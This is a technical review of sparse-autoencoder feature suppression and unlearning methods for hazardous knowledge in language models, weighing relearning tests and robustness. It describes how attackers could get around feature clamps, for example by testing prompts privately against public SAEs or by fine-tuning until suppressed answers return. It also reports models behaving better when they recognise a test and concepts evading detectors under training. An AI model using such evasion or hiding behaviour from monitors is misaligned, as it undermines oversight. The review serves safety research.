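Muhamed and colleagues tested this with gemma-2-2b-it and their Guardrails method, again with 20 features clamped at −500. They trained the model on the WMDP-Bio test questions for 10 epochs, or passes through the data, and measured its accuracy on the same questions throughout training. They varied whether the clamp was on during training, during testing or both. They also trained a model that had already gone through RMU.

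| Starting model | Clamp in training | Clamp in testing | Accuracy on WMDP-Bio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Off | Off | Falls at first, then rises |
| Original | Off | On | Rises gradually |
| Original | On | Off | Near chance for about six epochs, then recovers |
| Original | On | On | Near chance for about seven epochs |
| After RMU | Off | Off | Rises quickly and ends above the fine-tuned original |
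| After RMU | Off | On | Stays near 25% |

The model had the same training in the last two rows, but it scored no better than guessing with the clamp on. Without the clamp, it answered more questions correctly than the fine-tuned original did. The clamp therefore suppressed the model's ability to answer the questions without removing it.

It is less clear why the clamp held after RMU but slowly failed on the original model. RMU had already changed how the model represents biology at the layer where the clamp acts, so the selected features may have fired on more tokens, or the clamp's distortion may have added to RMU's. Muhamed and colleagues don't test either explanation.

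The most relevant row for a provider that wants protection is the one with the clamp on throughout, since the provider has no reason to switch the clamp off for training. A clamped feature has the value −500 whatever the earlier layers do, so training can't reduce the model's error by making that feature fire more strongly. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as blocking the gradient, the signal used to adjust each weight during training. They suggest that the model then has to build new circuits instead of reactivating the old ones, which would explain the delay.

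But the clamp blocks only the paths through 20 features. The gradient still passes through all the other features and the reconstruction error, and the more than 20 layers after the clamp can learn to work with the distorted activity they receive. The clamp also pushes in the same directions every time it switches on, which should be fairly easy to learn to ignore. If so, the recovery after the sixth or seventh epoch is to be expected, and the delay depends on how much training the customer can buy.

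The high learning rate, rather than blocked learning, may explain part of the delay. The original model's accuracy also fell at first without a clamp, and Muhamed and colleagues attribute this to the high learning rate, which temporarily undid the model's instruction tuning. A model in that state may fail to give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question even if its weights still contain the biology. The model trained with the clamp and tested without it had a further handicap, because it had learned to answer from strongly distorted activity but was tested on normal activity. Its score near chance can't mean that biology had disappeared from the weights, since the same model scored well above chance before training.

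Muhamed and colleagues report, as further evidence of blocked learning, that the training loss with the clamp on was much higher on WMDP-Bio than on MMLU. But the clamp rarely switches on for MMLU questions, so the loss on biology would be higher from the first step even if the model were learning at a normal rate. How fast the loss fell would be better evidence. MMLU accuracy declined moderately in the later epochs of training with the clamp on.

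The researchers repeated the experiment with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵, and accuracy barely changed in any configuration. They propose that providers limit the learning rate as an extra defence. This would give little protection on its own, because a customer might only need to train for longer. Ten epochs at a tenth of the rate move the weights roughly as far as one epoch at the full rate. A limit on total training would be harder to get around, but it would also restrict legitimate customers.

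### Why the test questions are the wrong training data

Training on the test questions can teach a model the answers whether or not it ever knew them, since a model that sees each question ten times with its correct answer can memorise many of the answers. The rise in accuracy under the clamp therefore shows that the clamp doesn't stop a model from giving newly taught answers, but it is little evidence of whether the original knowledge came back.

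It is just as hard to treat the slow rise as evidence that the clamp removed the knowledge. Testing for removal, as defined at the start, requires a comparison with a model that lacked the knowledge and was then trained on the same questions in the same way. All six configurations started from a model that had learned biology during its original training, so none of them provides that comparison.

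The test also doesn't match what an attacker would want, which is to train the model on facts they have and recover others they don't. Someone who already has the questions and the correct answers gains nothing by training a model to repeat them.

### Testing on facts left out of the training

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test around this danger. They start with a strict definition. Suppose a model has learned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If an unlearning method has fully removed this fact, the resulting weights should be no different, apart from random variation, from those it would have produced had the answer been the other year. Written with Y for the answer, θ for the original weights and U for the unlearning method, the condition is

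I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so they estimate it:

1. Collect facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Split the facts at random into a training part T and a test part V.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T and measure its accuracy on V.

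Training on T can't teach the model the facts in V, so if accuracy on V rises well above chance, the weights must still have held those facts after unlearning. This test works when the unlearning method has given the model a general tendency to withhold a kind of fact, because training on some of the facts weakens the tendency for all of them.

Deeb and Roger filtered WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions down to 785 to meet the first condition. Some of the original questions asked for the same fact in different words, and others tested a skill, such as predicting a program's output, that practice on similar questions would improve. They divided the remaining questions into five groups of 157, trained on four groups and tested on the fifth. They did the same with historical dates, with groups of MMLU subjects and with invented birthdays, which they first taught to the model.

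They applied three methods to Llama 3 8B. One was RMU. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the forget set worse and the retain set better. The third method trains it on incorrect answers. For each, they chose settings that cost at most 5% of the accuracy on other material, and then calculated

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining)

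The recovery rate was at least 88% for everything the model had learned in its original training. Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. On historical dates, the unlearned facts were still easy to recover even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%.

The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge the attack recovers, because a model with no knowledge would still guess a quarter of the answers correctly. If the original model scored 60% on V after retraining, a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 25/60, or 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would correspond to an accuracy of about 53%, which is 80% of the original's lead over chance, so most of the knowledge would still have returned.

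The result was different for invented birthdays. The recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on incorrect answers, but high after RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored less deeply and are easier to erase, and they warn that tests on such facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is. The warning applies to a large share of the literature, because models must also be trained on TOFU's facts about fictitious authors before they can unlearn them.

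The birthday results also show how much recovery depends on keeping the facts independent. In an earlier version of the data, a few names appeared more than once with different dates, and retraining recovered the forgotten birthdays. Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates after a reviewer's question, and retraining no longer recovered the birthdays for two of the three methods. To check the corrected data, they applied the same retraining to a model that had never learned the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2%.

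Researchers also tested whether retraining recovers knowledge that is definitely still in the model. They taught the birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, froze them, and trained only the second half to stop giving some of the birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly brought it back up to 83%.

A low recovery rate wouldn't prove that the facts were removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, fine-tuning the model to reveal some facts would not help it reveal the rest. The design also doesn't work for skills, because practising half of a skill improves the other half. The groups are small enough that each accuracy figure has a margin of error of up to about 5.5 points.

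### Relearning after other unlearning methods

Those results cover three methods on one model family from 2024, and later work has reported better resistance for some newer methods. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) compares methods on Llama 3.2 under a retraining attack. Gradient ascent was very vulnerable, and negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler variant that treats the forget set as answers to avoid, was less so. The paper's own method, SSIUU, was the most stable. The paper also measured how much each neuron contributed for or against the answer. The correlation between these contributions before and after the attack was 0.73 for gradient ascent, 0.87 for NPO and 0.99 for SSIUU.

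Its explanation is that at least one common unlearning method seems to create neurons that suppress the forgotten answer, while leaving in place those that support it. The support even grew stronger, and retraining disturbed the balance between the two. A clamp also suppresses behaviour while leaving the underlying knowledge intact, but it is outside the weights, so training can't weaken it directly and can restore the behaviour only by bypassing it.

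*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compares unlearned models with one that never saw the forgotten data, a comparison the Guardrails experiment lacked. The unlearned models forget a tenth of a dataset, and then all the models train on a random tenth of that forgotten data. The study measures extraction strength, which is high when a model can produce the rest of an answer from its first few words. Extraction strength stays low throughout this training in the model that never saw the data, so an unlearning method does well if its curve stays close to that model's. NPO came closest, especially with the study's own update method, which updates whole weight matrices together instead of each weight separately. After RMU, extraction strength rebounded more sharply with ordinary updates than with the new ones.

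Whether a method aims to remove knowledge or suppress it is a poor guide to how well it does on these tests. *SoK* classes gradient ascent and its variants, including gradient difference and NPO, as attempts at removal. It classes RMU, training on incorrect answers and SAE edits as attempts at suppression. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, retraining undid methods from both groups when the knowledge came from the original training. On birthdays, training on incorrect answers held up about as well as gradient difference.

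No SAE-based edit appears to have passed a relearning test on held-out facts. The closest claim is for ARIA, a method from *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) that doesn't change the weights or clamp anything. A linear classifier monitors SAE features as the model writes, and the system answers "I don't know" if the classifier detects the forbidden subject. Forgetting changed by less than 1% under three attacks, some aimed at the weights and others at how the system generates text.

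Such stability is plausible because a system that replaces the answer also hides whatever the model has relearned. Li, Duan and colleagues prove that, if the replacement itself reveals nothing, the expected leakage is at most the classifier's miss rate multiplied by the worst possible leak. However, fine-tuning can change the activity that the classifier reads, which could raise the miss rate and weaken the guarantee. Like the model that kept scoring 25% after RMU, ARIA shows that a control can outlast some fine-tuning if the provider keeps it attached, but not that the knowledge has gone.

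A held-out test of clamping would be fairly simple to run. A provider would select features for all of hazardous biology, keep the clamp on during training and testing, fine-tune the model on some of the facts in the pruned WMDP, and test it on the others. Fine-tuning a second model on unrelated multiple-choice questions would show whether the clamp weakens even without training on hazardous biology.

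The clamp would probably do badly on Deeb and Roger's test. The test is least effective against methods that hide each fact separately, whereas this method clamps the same 20 features for every biology question. A model that has learned to work around the clamp on influenza questions would probably do so on anthrax questions too.

### Does fine-tuning move the features?

Muhamed and colleagues attribute the resistance they found to the stability of the model's internal geometry. They rely on the superficial alignment hypothesis that a model's representations form during its original training and barely change during later fine-tuning. In support, they compared activations before and after fine-tuning and found that the vectors pointed in nearly the same directions, with a cosine similarity close to 1, and had hardly changed in length. If the model still represents biology in the same way,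 the selected features should keep firing and the clamp should keep working.

Nearly identical activations can produce quite different features. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and passed its activations through SAEs trained on the original model. The table gives the cosine similarity between the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, both raw and as SAE features, at an early and a late layer out of 26.

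| Training task | Raw, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The first three tasks used only 2,000 examples each, and the last used 50. The features drifted further as training continued, and the pattern held for dictionaries of about 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 features.

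A small change in angle can matter this much because activation vectors are long compared with the contribution of a single feature. Suppose a vector has length 100 and fine-tuning turns it until its cosine similarity with the original is 0.996. The change at right angles to the original is then about 9 units. This would hardly affect any one feature if it were spread evenly over a thousand dimensions, but it could switch off a feature with an activation of 9 if it were concentrated along a few directions. Chopra found that the changes at layer 7 were concentrated, with a single direction accounting for 68% to 79% of their variance in three of the four tasks.

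Cosine similarity is also dominated by whatever the model represents most strongly, which is rarely the unwanted subject. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) compared the three strongest directions in a Qwen model's activations on background text with the three strongest that remained in its activations on the forget set after they removed the background directions. The background directions had about 329 times as much energy (squared length). A vector with those proportions could lose everything specific to the forgotten subject and still have a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original. Muhamed and colleagues' measurement therefore can't establish that the biology features survived fine-tuning.

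Chopra did not test a clamp, so what follows is an inference. A fixed clamp relies on choosing, before the customer's training, which features to monitor and what share of tokens should trigger it. If the features fire less often on biology after training, requests that used to trigger the clamp will fall below the threshold. If they fire more often on other subjects, the clamp will start to disrupt harmless requests. Either change could happen without any bad intent. Chopra examined the ten features at layer 7 that training on mathematics disrupted most, and half had descriptions unrelated to the task.

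Several things limit how far this applies to Guardrails. Guardrails works at layer 3, and in Chopra's results the features drifted much less at layer 7 than at layer 22. You also can't tell from a low similarity across all features whether any particular 20 have moved. And Guardrails already depends on features surviving one round of fine-tuning, because its SAE was trained on the base model but is used on the instruction-tuned version. But Muhamed and colleagues chose the features and set the threshold after the instruction tuning, so they could adapt to whatever had changed.

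However, Chopra's tasks were unrelated to biology. An attacker would train on biology, which seems more likely to shift the features that the clamp depends on. The clamp on the original model gradually failed, which could be because these features shifted or because the model learned other ways to reach the answers. Recording the share of biology tokens that activate the selected features after each epoch would distinguish the two explanations, because a shift in the features should lower that share, while learning other ways to reach the answers would not necessarily do so.

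Drift would be the easier problem to fix, because choosing features and setting the threshold require only forward passes. A provider could repeat both steps after each customer's training, before serving the new model. Repeating them would not help if the features still fired and the model had learned to answer anyway.

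## Can the suppression be written into the weights?

Researchers can write the suppression into the weights, so that a model does badly on an unwanted subject without a clamp running, even on someone else's computer. But the edit may leave the knowledge in place. Three methods from 2025 (CRISP, SSPU and PISCES) use sparse features to suppress knowledge this way, and a fourth uses them to stop a model from picking up unwanted behaviour during training. Only the PISCES study retrained its edited models to test whether the knowledge would return, and they regained between half and two-thirds of their original accuracy.

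### Training the features to stay quiet

CRISP chooses features by how often and how strongly they fire on the forget and retain sets, then trains the model to stop activating them. It uses LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W and learns a small correction made from two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + BA

For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights and a correction of rank 8, this means training 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Ashuach and colleagues train the correction on a weighted sum of three losses:

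unlearning loss = mean of (aᵢ + λc) over forget-set tokens and chosen features

retention loss = mean of ‖h − h₀‖² over retain-set tokens

coherence loss = mean of ‖h − h₀‖² at the final layer, over 20 short harmless explanations

Here aᵢ is the activation of a chosen feature, c is the mean activation of all the SAE's features at that token, and h and h₀ are the residual-stream vectors in the trained and original models. The first loss reduces the activation of the chosen features on hazardous text. The second keeps the model's activity unchanged on ordinary biology text, and the third is meant to keep its writing fluent on topics close to the hazard.

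The term λc penalises activity in all features, so it could discourage others from taking over, but its effect is weak. The best setting for Llama-3.1-8B was λ = 40 with up to ten chosen features per layer. With that setting and an SAE of 32,000 features, lowering one of ten chosen features by 1 reduces the loss by about 1/10, while lowering any other feature by 1 reduces it by 40/32,000, which is about 80 times less.

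The table compares CRISP with RMU on biology. "Benign biology" means the school and college biology questions from MMLU. Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings for each method and chose among them using separate questions.

| Model and method | WMDP-Bio | Benign biology | MMLU | Fluency (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 68.29% | 76.81% | 61.15% | 1.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 34.54% | 67.75% | 59.50% | 0.56 |
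| Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP | 30.93% | 74.13% | 60.28% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 55.26% | 55.27% | 46.30% | 1.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 27.79% | 48.77% | 42.77% | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CRISP | 29.67% | 54.45% | 46.33% | 0.92 |

CRISP left Llama with 14% of its above-chance accuracy on hazardous biology and 95% on benign biology. RMU left it with 22% and 83%, respectively. On Gemma, RMU suppressed hazardous biology slightly more than CRISP did but damaged benign biology much more. These results include a direct test of benign biology, so they are better evidence of precision than most clamping studies offer.

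The largest side effect was reduced fluency. Claude Sonnet 4 graded how well each model continued 100 openings on subjects such as antiviral drugs and antibiotic resistance. Llama's score fell by 38% after CRISP and by 55% after RMU. After RMU, a sentence about viral replication could become a string of disconnected words. The comparison probably favours CRISP somewhat, because its training includes a coherence loss, which RMU lacks. That loss uses explanations of vaccines, immune responses and similar topics, which Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote.

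Fluency also accounts for most of CRISP's lead in the overall score, which is a harmonic mean of all the measures. With Llama, CRISP scored 60.10 and RMU scored 52.51, but RMU would have scored 58.5 if it had matched CRISP's fluency and nothing else had changed. On questions about Harry Potter, RMU had the higher overall score with Llama. CRISP lowered Llama's accuracy further than RMU did (to 29.52%, against 34.19%), but it left Llama's writing less fluent. With Gemma, CRISP was ahead on Harry Potter too.

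### Steering the weight updates with a subspace

SSPU, short for SAE-Guided Subspace Projection Unlearning, is the weight-editing method that Wang, Li and colleagues tested on reworded cybersecurity questions. It modifies RMU by using sparse features to restrict both the random direction of RMU's training target and the changes to the weights:

1. Rank the SAE's features by their mean squared activation on the forget set.
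2. Use the directions of the highest-ranked features to define a "relevant" subspace, which contains every vector that can be made by adding multiples of those directions. Define an "irrelevant" subspace in the same way from the lowest-ranked features.
3. Draw a random vector, keep only the part that lies in the irrelevant subspace, and train the activations on forget-set text towards it.
4. Keep activations on retain-set text close to the original, as RMU does.
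5. Penalise any part of a weight change that lies outside the relevant subspace.

With U for a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the relevant subspace, and p₀ and p for the weights before and after training, the last penalty is

Σ ‖(I − UUᵀ)(p − p₀)‖²

For cybersecurity, the relevant features concerned such things as cyber threats and encryption. The irrelevant ones concerned profits, churches and the surname Jones.

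Wang, Li and colleagues describe the irrelevant subspace as at right angles to every relevant direction, but nothing in these steps ensures that. They used 1,024 features, and the residual stream of gemma-2-2b-it has 2,304 dimensions. If the relevant subspace has 1,024 dimensions and the irrelevant directions are as aligned with it as random ones would be, about 44% (1,024/2,304) of the target's squared length still lies in the relevant subspace. The method may still work well, but the target is less cleanly separated from the forgotten subject than the name suggests.

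SSPU lowered accuracy on WMDP-Cyber from 37.59% to 23.91%, about the level of guessing, while RMU lowered it to 27.13%. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 56.83% to 55.55% with SSPU, slightly more than with RMU (56.00%). Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell less with SSPU, from 43.75% to 42.08%, compared with 39.80% for RMU. Steering against one cybersecurity feature on every input, at a strength of −200, reduced GSM8K accuracy to zero and still left WMDP-Cyber accuracy at 29.94%.

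These results provide little evidence about whether the model kept harmless knowledge of computing. The retain set was Wikipedia text, and the side-effect tests covered general knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics. The model also started only 12.6 points above chance on WMDP-Cyber, so it had little knowledge to suppress.

The edit held up when Wang, Li and colleagues reworded the questions as adversarial prompts, and accuracy stayed at or below 25% on all four sets. With feature steering, accuracy rose to between 33% and 42%, roughly the same range as the unedited model's scores on the original questions. They did not test whether retraining brings the answers back.

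### Editing what neurons write

PISCES changes the weights by direct calculation instead of training. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, apply it to the feed-forward part of each layer, also called the MLP, where earlier research suggests that models store many of their facts. The MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) vᵢ

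Here aᵢ(x) is how strongly neuron i responds to the input, and vᵢ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream when it responds. The vectors vᵢ are model parameters, so changing one changes what that neuron contributes from then on.

An SAE trained on MLP outputs can also split up the individual vectors, because the outputs are sums of them. PISCES uses this to find and edit the neurons that write a concept:

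1. Find SAE features whose directions promote words for the concept, and check them by hand. For Greek culture, the researchers kept a feature that promoted variants of "Greek" and rejected one that also promoted "Italians" and "Egyptians".
2. Encode every vᵢ with the SAE, and record the highest value m that each chosen feature reaches in any of them.
3. Select the neurons in which the feature's value is at least τm, where τ is a threshold between 0 and 1.
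4. Set the feature's value in those neurons to −μm, decode, and put the result in place of vᵢ.

Suppose a Harry Potter feature has a maximum of 2, with τ = 0.5 and μ = 10. A neuron with a value of 1.5 exceeds the threshold of 1, so its value becomes −20. The neuron, which used to push the residual stream towards Harry Potter, now pushes it away. PISCES reverses the sign for neurons that usually have negative activations on the subject. The edit overwrites part of what the neuron contributed and builds something like a negative clamp into the weights, which acts whenever the neuron activates.

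PISCES does not add back the reconstruction error, so an edited vector loses whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. This is why Gur-Arieh and colleagues edit only the neurons that write the concept strongly. In Gemma, erasing concepts with more selected features tended to reduce MMLU accuracy more, which they attribute to the accumulation of reconstruction errors.

They tested eleven concepts, including golf, guns, uranium and Harry Potter, with open-ended questions, and another language model graded the answers. The table gives each score as a percentage of the unedited model's and includes MEMIT, which edits individual facts in the weights. "Similar subjects" are topics related to the concept, such as *Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter.

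| Model and method | Concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it, MEMIT | 16.1% | 38.0% | 56.9% | 52.1% |
| Gemma-2-2b-it, RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 92.3% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-2-2b-it, PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 97.2% | 51.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8b-it, MEMIT | 24.5% | 58.7% | 92.8% | 100.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8b-it, RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8b-it, PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 99.4% | 65.4% |

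Before fine-tuning, PISCES and RMU did about equally well on Llama. The researchers then fine-tuned each edited model on text about the concept, leaving out sentences that might answer the test questions. Models edited with PISCES regained 43% of their lost accuracy on Gemma and 63% on Llama, while those edited with RMU regained 74% and 93%.

On Gemma, MEMIT resisted retraining as well as PISCES did, but it also cut the model's MMLU score by almost half. A badly damaged model may relearn slowly because it learns everything slowly, so resistance to retraining is impressive only when the rest of the model still works, as it does after PISCES.

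The recovered share may overstate how much knowledge was still in the weights. Facts about Harry Potter are related, so a model could infer some of the answers from related text, and there was no comparison with a model that had never learned the concept. But longer training might have recovered more. Still, the model recovered so many answers after training on text filtered to exclude them that the knowledge was probably not completely removed.

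In preliminary tests on five concepts, adversarial prompts had almost no effect on models edited with PISCES or RMU, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues left these prompts out of the main evaluation. But retraining restored most of what RMU had suppressed, so a model's resistance to adversarial prompts is poor evidence that a concept has been removed. The same applies to SSPU's results on reworded questions.

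PISCES depends heavily on the SAE. It worked best for concepts with clear, closely matching features, such as golf and baseball, and worse for uranium, which had none. Across the eleven concepts in Gemma, the correlation between how well the features matched and the accuracy that remained was −0.72. PISCES also doesn't edit the attention layers, which may store some of the knowledge.

### Keeping a concept out of new training

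Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes concept directions from a model's activations while it learns a new task. Ashuach and colleagues point out that CAFT is a way to control how a model generalises from its training, not a method for unlearning knowledge.

Suppose a model could fit a set of bad medical answers either by learning those answers or by becoming malicious in general. Ablation during training removes the component of the activations along a direction that represents malice. Increasing the activations along that direction then doesn't reduce the training error, so training doesn't push the model to strengthen it. The developer can stop ablating once training ends, and the resulting weights will have learned the task without that direction. But the weights still hold whatever the model knew before this training, so the method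 is poorly suited to suppressing hazardous biology that a model has already learned.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, pursue the same aim with a penalty instead of ablation. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and selected 20 features at layer 20. Each feature had to make the original model misaligned when they steered it one way and make a badly trained model less misaligned when they steered it the other way. For features that rise with misalignment, the penalty during fine-tuning is

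Σ max(0, fᵢ − fᵢ⁰)²

where fᵢ is the feature's activation in the model under training and fᵢ⁰ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original. For features that fall with misalignment, the two change places. The penalty is zero unless training moves a feature in the harmful direction, so the model can still change in other ways.

Without the penalty, training on wrong financial advice made 40% of the model's answers to unrelated prompts misaligned. A very strong penalty cut this to 2.8%, but made 12% of answers incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu also froze the layers after layer 20, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with little extra incoherence, and the model still learned to give the wrong financial advice. They measured this on prompts they had not used to choose the features, which makes the result more convincing than many of the persona-steering results.

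The protection held for one pass through the training data. With further passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties.

### Quiet features and remaining knowledge

That return is the closest thing to direct evidence for an objection to all these methods, that a model can keep the monitored features suppressed while producing the same behaviour by other means. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations. The SAE's features might have changed meaning during training, the layers after layer 20 might have learned a way around the penalty, or misalignment might have moved to other directions at or before layer 20.

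Their evidence favours the last explanation. Misalignment returned even when they froze the later layers, so those layers did not need to change. It disappeared when they replaced the relapsed model's layer 20 activations with the original model's at each token it generated. They also repeated the feature search on the relapsed model and found new features at the same layer that could control the behaviour. Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower. They have less evidence against the possibility that the features changed meaning, because they mainly checked that the SAE could still reconstruct the activations well.

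In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe three things that can happen to a concept when developers train a model against a detector for it. The concept can move to a new direction, disappear from the layer, or survive in a form that no linear probe can read. In the third case, a layer with two coordinates might encode the concept as (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when it is present and as (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is absent. Each coordinate averages zero whether or not the concept is present, and no weighted sum of the two can distinguish presence from absence, but their product is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. In an experiment with bird photographs, Fel and colleagues found that projecting out a concept could leave this kind of nonlinear trace.

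In most of their settings, a new linear probe trained on the finished model could detect the concept again. In an experiment on models that cheat at tasks to earn reward, the original detector deteriorated much more when training could directly adjust the activations that the detector read. CRISP's unlearning loss also directly adjusts the activations of its chosen features. If those features are inactive after training, the training has met its target, but that is not independent evidence that the model has lost the concept.

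However, the objection applies to CRISP in a slightly different form. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's training data kept rewarding bad advice, which pushed the model to find another route to misalignment. CRISP's losses don't reward the model for keeping its hazardous knowledge, and the model's WMDP-Bio score fell close to chance, so it evidently wasn't answering those questions by another route. The knowledge is more likely to have stayed where it was, unused, than to have moved.

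The choice of layers makes this more plausible. In Llama, CRISP suppressed features as late as layer 28, but it trained only layers 3 to 9 of the model's 32, so any facts stored in the later layers are unchanged. SSPU changed even less, adjusting one group of MLP weights in layers 1 to 3. Fine-tuning such a model on hazardous biology would supply the pressure that CRISP's own training lacked, and might only need to restore the early signals that lead the later layers to use those facts. PISCES looks for features in every layer, which may partly explain why it withstood retraining better than RMU, which changes only a few layers, as CRISP and SSPU do. Nobody has tested this explanation.

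In CRISP, "persistent" means that the suppression stays in place when someone copies the model, unlike a clamp. It does not affect earlier copies that are already public. Nor does "persistent" mean that the suppression survives further training. The CRISP preprint reports no relearning test in its main text or appendices, and Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that information may remain in the model and that resistance to adversarial extraction is an open question. The abstract of the version published at the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026 describes CRISP as "successfully removing harmful knowledge", but the multiple-choice results show only that the knowledge is suppressed and do not test whether it was removed.

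## Is feature suppression reliable enough for deployment?

Feature suppression is not reliable enough to be the only safeguard against a model giving users dangerous knowledge. It can be one of several safeguards on a hosted model, and Anthropic already uses a related technique to audit models before release. No company appears to use feature suppression to protect a commercial product.

### Who has access

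How much protection an edit gives depends on what people can do to the model.

| Who has access | Edits that still apply | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Users of a hosted model | Run-time clamps and edits to the weights | An unusual request gets a correct hazardous answer, or a harmless one gets a confident wrong answer |
| Customers who can fine-tune it | Edits to the weights, and a clamp if the provider keeps it attached | After training, the clamp stops switching on or the model answers despite it |
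| Holders of the weights | Only edits to the weights | Someone retrains the model and shares the result |

Clamping a feature is most likely to work against users of a hosted model. Muhamed and colleagues designed Guardrails for attackers who can send requests but can't access the weights. They acknowledge that other researchers have proposed attacks in which harmful behaviour continues while the model's activations look normal, but argue that these attacks are less effective without access to gradients and activations.

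That defence is weaker for a company that hosts an open model. Neuronpedia lists public SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and Llama 3.3 70B, among others. An attacker could download the same model and SAE, guess which features the company clamps, and test reworded prompts in private until those features stay inactive. With a private model, the attacker must test prompts on the live service, where the provider can log the attempts and block the account.

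If a customer's fine-tuning stops the clamp from switching on, the failure may go unnoticed. A customer who trains a model to summarise contracts has no reason to ask it about viruses, so the provider would have to test every fine-tuned model with hazardous questions.

Developers can't recall weights once they are public, so they can't fix a suppression that fails. Models edited with PISCES, the most resistant of the SAE-based weight edits tested against retraining, still regained about half to two-thirds of their original accuracy. Such an edit may slow down a casual user, but a developer shouldn't publish weights on the assumption that the knowledge is gone.

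### Running costs and small models

Running an SAE adds little computation unless it has a very large number of features. The residual stream of gemma-2-2b-it has 2,304 dimensions, so encoding one token with 16,384 features takes about 38 million multiplications, roughly 1.5% of what the model itself needs. With a million features, it would take 2.3 billion, almost as many as the model.

But a clamp on 20 features needs only those features' encoder vectors and directions, so it takes about 2 × 20 × 2,304, or 92,000, multiplications per token. Most of the 3.6–7.3% slowdown measured for Guardrails should be avoidable. (A TopK SAE would still need the full calculation, because whether one feature is active depends on how strong the others are.)

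A long input can dilute a hazardous passage, just as added small talk can, until the share of tokens that activate the features falls below the clamp's threshold. If the share crosses the threshold halfway through a conversation, later layers have already processed the earlier tokens without the clamp and stored the results for reuse. The provider must then reprocess those tokens with the clamp on or let the model keep using the unclamped results. Measuring the share over short stretches of text would catch more hazardous passages, but it would probably also raise more false alarms.

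Each layer of each model also needs its own SAE. Muhamed and colleagues note that training SAEs can take a lot of computing power, though the same SAEs can serve many uses. A developer that releases several models a year would have to train new SAEs, choose features, set thresholds and repeat the safety tests for each one.

The largest gap in the evidence is the shortage of tests on large models. Most results on hazardous biology come from Gemma models with about two billion parameters, and the largest model in the main weight-editing studies has eight billion. Researchers have steered features in GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet to change the models' behaviour, but they did not try to suppress a field of knowledge. Muhamed and colleagues leave larger models and other model families to future work.

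It is unclear whether suppression would work better or worse in larger models. A larger model may have cleaner features, which would help, but it may also store a fact in more places or be able to work it out from ordinary chemistry whose features nobody clamped. Current models often reason for thousands of tokens before they answer, which gives them many more chances to work out a suppressed fact than when they answer a multiple-choice question with one letter.

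### Suppression as an audit tool

A model may behave better when it recognises a scenario as a test, and Anthropic's audits address this problem. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that in Anthropic's investigation, features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. These features also fired on emails written to tempt the model into blackmail. When researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

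Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the model's safety testing, included the same kind of test. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran automated behavioural audits, tests of deception and sycophancy, and a biology exam while inhibiting the model's representations of being tested. The Opus 4.6 card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in misuse and in cooperation with harmful system prompts, and limited effects elsewhere.

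Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than in tests, which is what the audit is meant to detect. Or the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case the edit removed an ability it would still have in deployment. thezvi points out that it should be possible to find out which is right. The edit was also incomplete. It reduced how often the model wrote about being tested but had much less effect on awareness that the model didn't put into words.

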